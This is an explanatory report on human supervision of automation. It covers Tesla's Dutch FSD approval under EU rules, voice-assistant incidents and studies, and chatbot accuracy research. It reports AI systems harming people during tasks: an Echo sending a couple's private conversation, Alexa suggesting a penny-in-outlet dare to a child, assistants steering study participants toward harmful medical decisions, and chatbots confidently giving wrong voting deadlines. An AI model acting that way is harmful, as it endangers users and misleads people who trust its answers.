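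Regulation 171 allows drivers more time with their hands off the wheel than with their eyes off the road. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel within five seconds of letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin to stop at most ten seconds after that. The 2016 version of Autopilot could wait up to five minutes before showing its first message. It also stopped in its lane, whereas a car approved under Regulation 171 that has an automatic lane-change feature must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway when that is safe.

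These limits are much better than Autopilot's, but they might not have caught the driver in San Antonio. Under the regulation, a car can count a driver as attentive again after she looks at the road for 0.2 seconds, the same figure Ford used. The drafters require makers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as requiring a longer look before the timer resets. But unlike Euro NCAP, they give no number, so the protection depends on what each maker proposes and each authority accepts. The system could also still count a driver as watching the road when she is looking at a phone held in front of the windshield. The drafters acknowledge that monitoring cannot yet detect a driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else.

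Drivers who are steering by hand can face a tighter limit on looking away. Under the EU's separate rules on distraction warnings, which have covered all new cars since July 2026, a car traveling at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds. It seems odd to allow a longer look away when the automation is on. The justification would have to be that the system keeps the car in its lane while the driver looks away, but the system can make mistakes.

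The minimum penalty for repeated inattention is weak. The regulation requires manufacturers to lock a driver out for the rest of the trip only when prolonged inattention has led to more than one automatic stop. In 2016, Tesla was already suspending Autosteer after three alerts. The lockout can also end when the driver restarts the car, so a persistent driver could clear it about as easily as George McGee cleared his lockout.

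Several other provisions address failures from earlier cases:

- The car may not start a maneuver while it is warning the driver about her attention. If the car chooses the maneuver itself, it should tell her at least three seconds ahead where possible. Some American drivers complained that their Teslas turned without notice.
- Whatever the system does, including when it fails, the driver must have time to react and correct it safely.
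- When the driver switches the system off, no other function may automatically go on controlling the car's speed or steering. Autopilot's cruise control stayed on when drivers accidentally switched off the steering.
- The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the system may switch on only if that braking is functional. The NTSB had objected that Ford's customers could turn it off and keep using BlueCruise.

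The maker must also explain the system's abilities and limits in plain language, free of charge, and may not mislead customers about its level of automation. The drafters concede that neither they nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the material.

After approval, the maker must report any collision it learns of that set off an airbag or left someone needing medical assistance, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. Because the maker has to report only the collisions it learns of, the gap that delayed Ford's reports remains, although the maker must also run a program to collect data on how the system performs. Once a year it reports its known collisions, the distance driven with the system on, and how many times a car stopped because its driver was unresponsive. An authority can use these figures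 to calculate how often the most serious lapses occur, but the maker does not have to report ordinary attention warnings.

### What RDW tested

RDW issued its approval on April 10, 2026. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel on city streets and highways, as long as they watch the road and can take over immediately.

Regulation 171 does not cover all of this. Its original text leaves blank the paragraphs on hands-free driving and most of those on maneuvers that the car starts by itself. Countries have been amending it since, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars omit hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* explains that Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows exemptions for innovative technology that does not meet existing rules. According to Finland's transport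 agency, Traficom (2026), this route requires proof that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Ford obtained the same kind of exemption for BlueCruise, but only for motorways.

The testing took more than 18 months. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) of driving with the system in Europe. It compared Tesla's data from those test vehicles with data from recent Teslas without the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

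That is far more scrutiny than any US agency gave the product before customers had it. But 1.1 million miles is too few to establish how often the system crashes. At the US rates in Tesla's own safety report, average drivers would have had about two major collisions over that distance, and manually driven Teslas would probably have had one or none. RDW may have relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking. The drivers of test vehicles were also presumably more careful than ordinary owners, so the data provide little evidence about what happens after a commuter has used the system for six months.

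RDW's later figures come from ordinary owners. By about mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered some 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) "without any relevant incidents". The agency does not define "relevant". If it means there were no major collisions at all, the record is surprisingly good, since even the rate Tesla reports for the system in the United States would imply two or three over that distance. RDW seems more likely to have left out collisions it considered unrelated to the software.

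RDW has also softened its main safety claim. When it announced the approval, it said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate on June 16, it said "at least as safe as" instead. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but RDW has not published the evidence for either.

Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that drivers have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. This goes beyond Regulation 171, which only requires manufacturers to offer information. A quiz could correct a driver who believes the car needs no supervision, but it would have helped less with McGee, who already knew the car needed supervision.

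### What outsiders cannot check

According to Popa, the assessment behind the approval has been confidential since Tesla asked for secrecy in 2024. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it and that it is as open as the law allows. Some secrecy is reasonable, since competitors could learn from Tesla's designs. It is harder to see why the number of attention warnings per thousand kilometers, or the method used to compare collisions, should be a trade secret.

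The secrecy became more of a problem on June 15, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that the data were misleading (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). RDW may well be right, since it ran its own tests and checked Tesla's analysis. But it is defending its own decision, and nobody outside the process can repeat the comparison.

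The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Six days after the approval, it wrote to RDW that the system's functions appeared to go beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171 (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC argued that there is no public evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires, such as automatic emergency braking. The IIHS studies of insurance claims and police reports also found no extra benefit from partial automation, but they covered much simpler systems and don't establish whether Tesla's has one.

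ETSC also objects that a closed committee voting on one company's product would set the direction of the rules for every carmaker. If the EU authorizes the system, the European Commission must then propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate it, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. This is a good reason to publish the safety case before the vote, whatever one thinks of the software. ETSC has also called for independent crash investigations with public findings, like those of the NTSB, which have supplied much of what is known about how drivers fail to supervise these systems.

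National officials had more practical doubts. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* summarizes emails that Reuters obtained. Hans Nordin of the Swedish transport agency was surprised that the system could exceed the speed limit. Jukka Juhola of the Finnish agency asked whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h (50 mph) on icy roads. Frank Schack Rasmussen, a Danish official, was impressed by how well the car handled rush hour in Copenhagen, but good performance in heavy city traffic is little evidence of how the system would handle ice.

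### Recognition and concessions

Other EU countries can recognize the Dutch approval on their own territory. By mid-September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so, without running their own tests, according to Popa. Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland followed. On November 20, Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system and the first of the EU's four most populous, after what its transport minister called a technical feasibility check (Tesla Mag's *FSD : l'Italie autorise Tesla Assisted Driving à titre provisoire* (2026)).

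The driver's duty differs between countries. Italy's ministry says that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026), while RDW says they need not. If an Italian driver's car lets her drive hands-free, she will probably assume that the rules allow it.

For approval across the EU, at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the population, must vote in favor in a committee of national officials. Pplware's *Itália ignora Bruxelas e aprova FSD da Tesla* (2026) calculates that the twelve countries and Germany, which has promised its support, have about 47% of the population. Even if all thirteen vote yes, Tesla needs at least two more countries that together have about 18%. France refused a national approval in July and has been testing the system on its roads since September. ETSC reports that Spain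 has not recognized the Dutch approval and that Sweden has indicated that it may vote against.

The committee has discussed the application without voting. The Commission moved the next meeting from December 1 to December 15, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. But in April, *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*, a Reuters report in The Standard, said that countries could still allow the system individually if it failed to win a majority. If Grassi's later account is correct, a rejection could take the system away from tens of thousands of people who already use it.

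While it waited, Tesla made concessions that US regulators never obtained. It gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called it misleading, and now sells the product as Tesla Assisted Driving (TechRadar, *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*). It also cut the margin by which the software may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, which RDW approved on November 3 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h (47 mph) to 55 km/h (34 mph). It is surprising that a safety regulator accepted the original margin, especially since Regulation 171 forbids makers to let drivers set a default margin above the limit.

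In mid-November, RDW also approved stricter monitoring. Warnings will come earlier, and drivers must hold the steering wheel when travelling faster than 130 km/h. If the car detects that a driver isn't paying attention during a maneuver, it will record a full strike against her. Drivers must scroll a wheel to confirm any increase above the speed the car has chosen, and the speed-limit sign on the screen flashes red when they exceed the limit. RDW found no unintended effects in its tests but left the release date to Tesla.

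UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* points out that Tesla was relaxing its American monitoring in the same period. Tesla needed approval from European governments, which could ask for changes before granting it, while the NTSB had no such power. This seems to explain the difference better than technology or driver behavior does. Regulators will probably lose some of this leverage once the EU has approved the system, though RDW can still impose measures on Tesla and, for now, requires it to report monthly instead of yearly.

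The new speed margin also shows a weakness in approving software that changes so often. IT之家 reports that Tesla introduced the margin in an update without mentioning it in the release notes. Drivers used to how the car behaved would have had to discover the change for themselves.

### China's rules after the Xiaomi crash

China has put more weight on regulating advertising. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 sedan hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing the three university students inside. By Xiaomi's account, the car was driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its assistance system on when it reached a stretch where roadworks had closed the lane. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit the barrier within a few seconds of the warning, at about 97 km/h (60 mph).

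If this account is right, the driver responded faster than most people in the simulator study that the NTSB cited, but she still had too little time. Someone who had been watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them, and so had the extra seconds that a driver loses by waiting for the car's alert.

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. It also restricted the testing of unfinished features on customers through software updates. That September, it published a draft of a mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems, which would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to pass tests on tracks and roads. The ministry proposed that the standard take effect in January 2027.

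Banning terms for the whole industry is quicker and fairer than California's approach of suing one company over two names. Britain plans a similar ban from January 2027, when only vehicles that nobody needs to monitor may be described as "self-driving" or "driverless", according to TechRadar. Under such a ban, the California judge would not have had to decide what buyers understood by "Full Self-Driving", though better wording would not have given the Xiaomi driver more time to react.

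### Published ratings

IIHS has no legal power over carmakers, but it tried to influence them by publishing its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation in March 2024. Of the 14 systems it tested, it rated none good, one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal, and 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

IIHS's criteria overlap with Regulation 171. IIHS wanted cars to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate warnings quickly, slow down if the driver did not respond, and then block the system from restarting. It also wanted the automation to stay off when the driver had unfastened her seat belt or disabled emergency braking. It was stricter than European regulators on lane changes, requiring the driver to start or confirm each one. A system that changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, like the one RDW approved, would fail that requirement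 however well it did so, because IIHS wanted to keep the driver involved.

A carmaker can ignore a poor rating if its customers do not mind it, and they may not, since many will prefer the system that warns them least often. Ratings can still be useful because a rating body can publish new criteria sooner than dozens of governments can agree on a regulation. They also let the public compare products, which RDW's confidential assessment does not.

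### Whether drivers behave differently

There seems to be no published study of how drivers behaved before and after any of these measures, including RDW's system assessment, IIHS's system ratings and China's restrictions on wording. The evidence on drivers is indirect, and most of it comes from the month-long trials.

Drivers in the Tesla trial learned to respond just in time to avoid a penalty. This suggests that Regulation 171's five-second limit will prevent long lapses, but that drivers will also learn to look away for four seconds at a time. At 70 mph, a car travels about 410 feet in that time. Europe's new strike for inattention during a maneuver looks more promising because it penalizes drivers when a mistake is most dangerous. More insistent reminders may not be enough by themselves, since the Volvo drivers who got the most urgent ones were still often distracted.

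The evidence for quizzes and advertising limits is weaker. Training did not prevent automation bias in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and the "AutonoDrive" experiment measured what people believed but did not observe their driving.

RDW is well placed to learn more, because it receives monthly data and Tesla is about to tighten the monitoring in cars already on the road. Warning counts alone would be misleading, because a stricter camera would issue more warnings even if drivers were as attentive as before, and the count would fall if drivers learned to look up just before a warning. To measure attention, Tesla would have to record how long drivers look away, using the same definition of looking away before and after the update.

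## Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as spoken helpers with few checks

Cars with partial automation monitor their drivers, and European regulators limit how long a driver may look away. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant have no comparable safeguard. They answer questions and carry out spoken requests without checking whether the user meant to ask for anything or heard the reply. For most requests in the 2010s this hardly mattered, because mistakes were obvious and did little harm.

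### Mostly music, lights and simple questions

Apple introduced Siri in 2011, and Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, in 2014. *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants, mostly on their smartphones* (Olmstead, 2017) reports that 46% of American adults used a voice assistant by spring 2017, usually on a phone. Only 39% of these users said the assistant responded accurately most of the time. Overreliance was probably uncommon, since most users already knew that the product made mistakes.

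Logs show more clearly what people asked for. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), a study by Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues, analyzed about 259,000 commands to 82 Alexa and 88 Google Home devices. The most common were for music, searches, and control of lights and other household devices. *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions* (Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie, 2024) found similar uses among 173 Google Assistant users between 2021 and 2023. About 63% of their spoken requests were to control a household device, play something or adjust the sound. Fewer than 2% of sessions included an answer taken from a web page.

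Errors were frequent. Mozilla reported that 11% of Alexa entries and 17% of Google Home entries in the earlier logs were requests the device had not understood or conversation it had mistaken for a command, though the two companies log errors differently. A user who asks for the kitchen light will easily notice if the wrong one turns on, but may have to look through the log to learn that the device misheard a conversation. About 70% of the users Ammari surveyed knew that the log existed, but only about 11% had ever viewed or deleted an entry.

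### From wake word to action

An Echo listens for a wake word, normally "Alexa". When it detects one, it turns on a blue light and starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. Software there transcribes the speech and works out the user's intent, such as setting a timer for 30 minutes. Alexa then carries out the request or speaks an answer.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained access to the software of one Echo to see how the first step works. The device scored sounds from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be the wake word. It normally started sending audio at scores above 0.57, but the threshold fell to 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed wake words. Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again with more powerful software. If they did not find it, they stopped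 the audio within a second or two. If they also detected it by mistake, ten seconds or more of private speech could reach Amazon.

The team also tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found sounds that falsely activated each one. On all but one, made by Xiaomi, the light reliably showed when the device was sending audio. People had to be looking at the light to notice it. Amazon also offered a tone, but customers had to turn it on themselves.

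After that, the user's main chance to catch an error is when she hears the reply. In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) gave the example of Alexa setting a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30 in a noisy kitchen. The company said customers normally hear such a mistake at once and can repeat the request. That works for a timer because the user knows what length she asked for. If she asks a factual question, she may hear only one answer, often without a source. A page of search results would let her compare several answers and read the text around them. To check a spoken answer, she has to pick up another device, so she loses the convenience of asking aloud.

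### The Portland recording

In 2018, an Amazon Echo recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees, who called and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. They had a device in every room, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*. Amazon said the software had misinterpreted their conversation several times in a row.

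| What the software took the conversation for | What followed |
|---|---|
| The wake word | The Echo began sending audio, which normally turns on the blue light |
| A request to send a message | The Echo asked aloud, "To whom?" |
| A name in the customer's contact list | The Echo asked aloud whether that name was right |
| The answer "right" | Alexa sent the recording |

The false wake word presumably got past two checks, since Amazon's servers are supposed to cut off the audio if they cannot confirm it.

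Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but the four errors were not independent. They all happened because two people kept talking near a device that was treating whatever they said as an answer. If the errors had been independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all four would have been one in 100 million. "Right" is also a common word in conversation. The confirmation was meant to check that the couple wanted to send a message, but it showed only that the software had detected something like "right" after the question.

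A spoken confirmation works much better when the user knows she is talking to the device. If she asks Alexa to message Dan and it names Stan instead, she can say no. In Portland, the couple apparently did not hear the questions or did not realize they had to answer, and the same speech recognition system that had wrongly detected a request also wrongly detected their consent. Suppose the system mistakes background talk for a "yes" 1% of the time in a quiet house but 30% of the time during a conversation. The confirmation would then stop 99% of unwanted messages in the quiet house but only 70% during the conversation, when false requests are also most likely.

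Alexa could have required a tap on a phone, or a spoken code that people would be unlikely to say by accident. Either would have been more reliable than a check that depended on interpreting the same conversation. Recognizing the owners' voices would not have helped, because the owners were the ones speaking.

Senators Jeff Flake and Christopher Coons wrote to Amazon that they feared the Echo had "performed precisely how it was designed" (GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*). Amazon replied that it was still improving wake-word accuracy and reducing false responses, but it announced no change to how Alexa confirmed messages. Better recognition makes the first error less common, but it doesn't make the confirmation step any more independent of that error.

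Amazon also told the senators that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, out of billions of interactions a month. The true number of such mistakes is probably higher, because the sender may never find out. The Portland couple learned of the recording only because the man who received it called them. A man in North Carolina had reported a similar case in 2017, in which his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

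### Television orders and a dangerous dare

A spoken confirmation seems to have worked better against orders triggered by television. In January 2017, a San Diego station covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. The anchor repeated "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", and viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one, Gizmodo reported. Many later accounts claimed the broadcast caused a wave of purchases.

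Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no one who had received a dollhouse because of the broadcast. When its staff tried to order products on two devices, Alexa showed each item and its price and required a spoken "yes". The broadcast may have started some orders, but the anchor did not say "yes" at the right moment to confirm them. In Portland, the conversation continued, so the software had more speech to misinterpret.

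Adweek reported that Amazon also doubted the original story, because the girl would have had to make four mistakes, two for each item. That argument is weak after the Portland case, in which the software made four mistakes too. Even if the device asks for confirmation, a child can say "yes", which does not show that the account holder agreed.

Amazon pointed out that customers could turn off voice purchasing or require a code, and could return physical products ordered by accident for free. But voice purchasing was on by default, so owners had to change a setting to get the stronger protections. Free returns are a useful safeguard because they work even if nobody notices the error until the box arrives, but there is no equivalent remedy once a colleague has heard a private recording.

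Broadcasts can also trigger actions that need no confirmation. In 2016, an NPR story about the Echo included a command to set the temperature to 70 degrees, which changed the setting on a listener's thermostat. Amazon tries to prevent this by recognizing broadcasts. According to Schönherr and colleagues, the Echo they examined stored 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and Amazon's servers held a larger set. If someone says the wake word on live television, the servers receive the same sound from many homes at once and can signal the devices to stop. This protects people who are not paying attention, but it cannot help when a single device picks up a private conversation.

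None of these measures would have prevented Alexa from suggesting a dangerous dare to a ten-year-old girl in December 2021. She had asked for a challenge, and Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, which could have electrocuted her. The suggestion reportedly came from an online article warning people against the dare (SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021)). Alexa had processed the request correctly, but its answer left out the warning, which the girl or her mother would have had a chance to see on a web page.

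The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted about the answer on December 26, and within two days Amazon had updated Alexa. The company told the BBC that it had taken "swift action to fix" the error, according to Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket*. Preventing the next such error is harder than fixing one a parent has reported, since a system that draws on the web can repeat any dangerous instruction it finds there. The person left to catch this error was a child, who could not be expected to know that the dare was dangerous.

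### Crisis statements and medical questions

Two studies from this period tested assistants on questions where a bad answer could cause serious harm. Their findings are now historical because the companies have since greatly changed or replaced the products.

In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health* (2016), Miner, Milstein and colleagues put nine questions and statements to 77 copies of four assistants (Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana) on 68 phones. They recorded whether each assistant recognized the problem, answered respectfully and referred the user to a suitable source of help. They did not estimate what share of the answers could have caused harm.

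Of the four assistants, only Siri and Google Now gave a suicide helpline in response to "I want to commit suicide", and only Cortana gave a helpline in response to "I was raped". None recognized "I am being abused" or "I was beaten up by my husband". Siri generally referred people who reported a heart attack to emergency services, but it did the same for a sore foot. The others did not recognize either problem. Excluding the sore foot, the assistants gave a referral in only 4 of the 20 combinations of urgent statement and assistant.

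The failure came when the software had to work out what the statements meant. All the assistants could repeat them word for word, so a user who saw the transcript on her screen would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Some replies made the failure obvious, such as Siri's statement that it did not know what the user meant by "I was raped", but they still left someone in a crisis to find help elsewhere.

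Apple responded within weeks by working with RAINN, a US organization that supports survivors of sexual violence, to improve Siri's replies (ATTN's *What Happens When You Tell Siri You've Been Sexually Assaulted*, 2016). As with the penny dare, the company corrected the failure after someone outside it found the problem.

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 adults written scenarios about medicines and emergencies. In one scenario, a person with a headache has asthma and a nut allergy and takes a blood thinner. Participants were asked to decide what to do by questioning Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words. A physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each decision could cause.

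| Assistant | Tasks | Tasks that ended in a decision | Potentially harmful decisions | Share of decisions | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 27% | 21% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 35% | 16% |
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 1.5% |
| Total | 394 | 168 | 49 | 29% | 12% |

Of the 49 harmful decisions, 27 could have been fatal. The 29% is a share of the decisions people reached. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a later paper, wrongly describes it as a share of queries, even though participants typically made about five attempts per task and more than half of the tasks ended without a decision.

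The participants trusted Siri most, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. They liked that Siri showed a transcript of their question and links to several websites. Both features make an answer easier to check. But Siri led to the most harmful decisions, mainly because it much more often gave people enough information to reach a decision. Alexa caused little harm because it could rarely help with these tasks.

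Some participants accepted answers that should have made them suspicious. One asked Siri how many drinks he could have while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m. labeled "chronic back pain", and he concluded that he could drink until ten. Another asked Google Assistant what to take for a hangover and got advice from Planned Parenthood's website that mentioned misoprostol, a drug used in abortions. Google Assistant named the website, but the participant still took the advice as an answer about hangovers.

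The researchers analyzed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the user alone in 20, the assistant alone in 13 and both in 11. This seems harsh on users. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the user left out a detail such as another medicine and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. A pharmacist would have asked what else the person was taking. Some users also asked a complete question first and shortened it only after the assistant failed to understand.

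The study probably overstates how often people would be harmed in practice. The researchers invented the scenarios and assumed the worst case when rating harm, and participants had to rely on the assistant when they might otherwise have called a doctor. The study also had no comparison group using ordinary web search, which matters because many of Siri's answers were web pages. However, the researchers counted a task without a decision as harmless, although failing to get help in an emergency can also be fatal.

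Current assistants are far more capable. Amazon built Alexa+ on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and has made it available to all US customers. The company says customers use it more than twice as much as the old Alexa, and for more complex requests. The failure rates from 2016 and 2018 therefore do not describe Alexa+, Google's Gemini or the current Siri. But they do show why a more helpful assistant needs to be much more accurate. The old Alexa led to a harmful decision in only 1.5% of tasks because it led to no decision in 92% of them. An assistant that led to a decision every time would have to be safe in 98.5% of tasks to do as little harm by this measure.

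### Siri features that Apple advertised too early

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of Siri that could draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar and take actions in her apps. In a demonstration, a user asked about her mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri found the details in the user's messages and emails. Apple promoted the new Siri in advertisements for the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. On March 7, 2025, Apple delayed the features until sometime in "the coming year", according to MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026), and withdrew the advertisements.

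Around the same time, a US advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Apple change or drop claims about the availability of some of its AI features. Customers sued, arguing that they had bought phones for features that did not exist. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $250 million (MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026)). The settlement covers certain iPhones bought in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, about 37 million devices (ACS's *Apple to pay iPhone users over delayed Siri AI*).

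Owners can expect $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim. The $250 million fund could not pay $25 each for more than about 10 million devices, even before legal costs. Owners have until December 21, 2026, to claim, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). Because Apple settled, no court decided whether the advertisements had misled buyers. An Apple shareholder filed a separate suit in June 2025, alleging that false statements about Siri had hurt the share price.

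Apple's advertisements misled people differently from Tesla's product names. Drivers could trust Autopilot too much because it was in their cars and usually worked, whereas iPhone owners could not rely on a missing feature, so they lost money but were in no danger. The advertised Siri would still have needed supervision. A user who has forgotten her mother's flight time and asks Siri for it will not notice if the answer comes from an old booking.

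Apple did release another feature that needed checking, AI summaries of notifications on the iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Readers could have opened the alerts to check, but the false summary appeared under the BBC's name, and summaries are meant to save people from reading the original.

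## Chatbots that tell the user to check the answer

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude usually display a notice near the chat window to warn users that the chatbot can make mistakes and ask them to check important information. The notice makes the user responsible for catching errors, much as a car manual makes the driver responsible. A written answer is easier to check than a spoken one, but as with voice assistants, the product does not monitor whether the user checks it.

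### What checking takes

Checking an answer takes time and either knowledge or another source, but first the user needs a reason to doubt it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when a tester asked Claude before the November midterm elections how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. A voter could have found the right dates on an official website in a few minutes, but she would have had no reason to look because the wrong dates were just as plausible.

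Companies intend the notice to make users doubt the chatbot's answers, but they print the same words under every answer, so users can't tell from the notice which ones to check. Checking every answer also becomes less rewarding as chatbots improve. Suppose each check takes three minutes. If 14% of answers are wrong, a user finds an error for every 21 minutes of checking, on average. If 1% are wrong, she finds one every five hours. It is therefore sensible to ask her to check only important details, such as a registration deadline, but this works less well when she doesn't realize that a detail matters.

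A chatbot's answer offers few clues that it is wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026). The chatbots were usually right, but their tone was just as confident when they were wrong. Gemini once gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to August 1, but not the arrivals on August 1 itself. Nobody could detect that mistake by reading the answer. Several chatbots also gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others. Asking twice might have exposed the problem, but most people presumably ask only once.

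Chatbots also seldom decline to answer. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, four chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions about the news, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. A refusal is annoying, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Can readers pick out the wrong answers?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with a short explanation of each. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

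The team measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. They calculated the same score for the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. They obtained this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

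| Model | Readers' score | Score for the model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence, which readers never saw, was a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

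A second experiment varied the wording. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The team then simulated a chatbot that expressed doubt only when its internal confidence was low, by keeping only the responses whose wording matched that confidence. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

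But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not give them a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the answer or put off the decision.

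Users met errors more often in the experiment than they would in ordinary use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They also told people in the trivia experiment not to look anything up. All three models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, though the remaining mistakes may be no easier to recognize.

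Medical questions add another difficulty, because the user has to describe the problem before the chatbot can help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group using their own sources. The models chose the right next step, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

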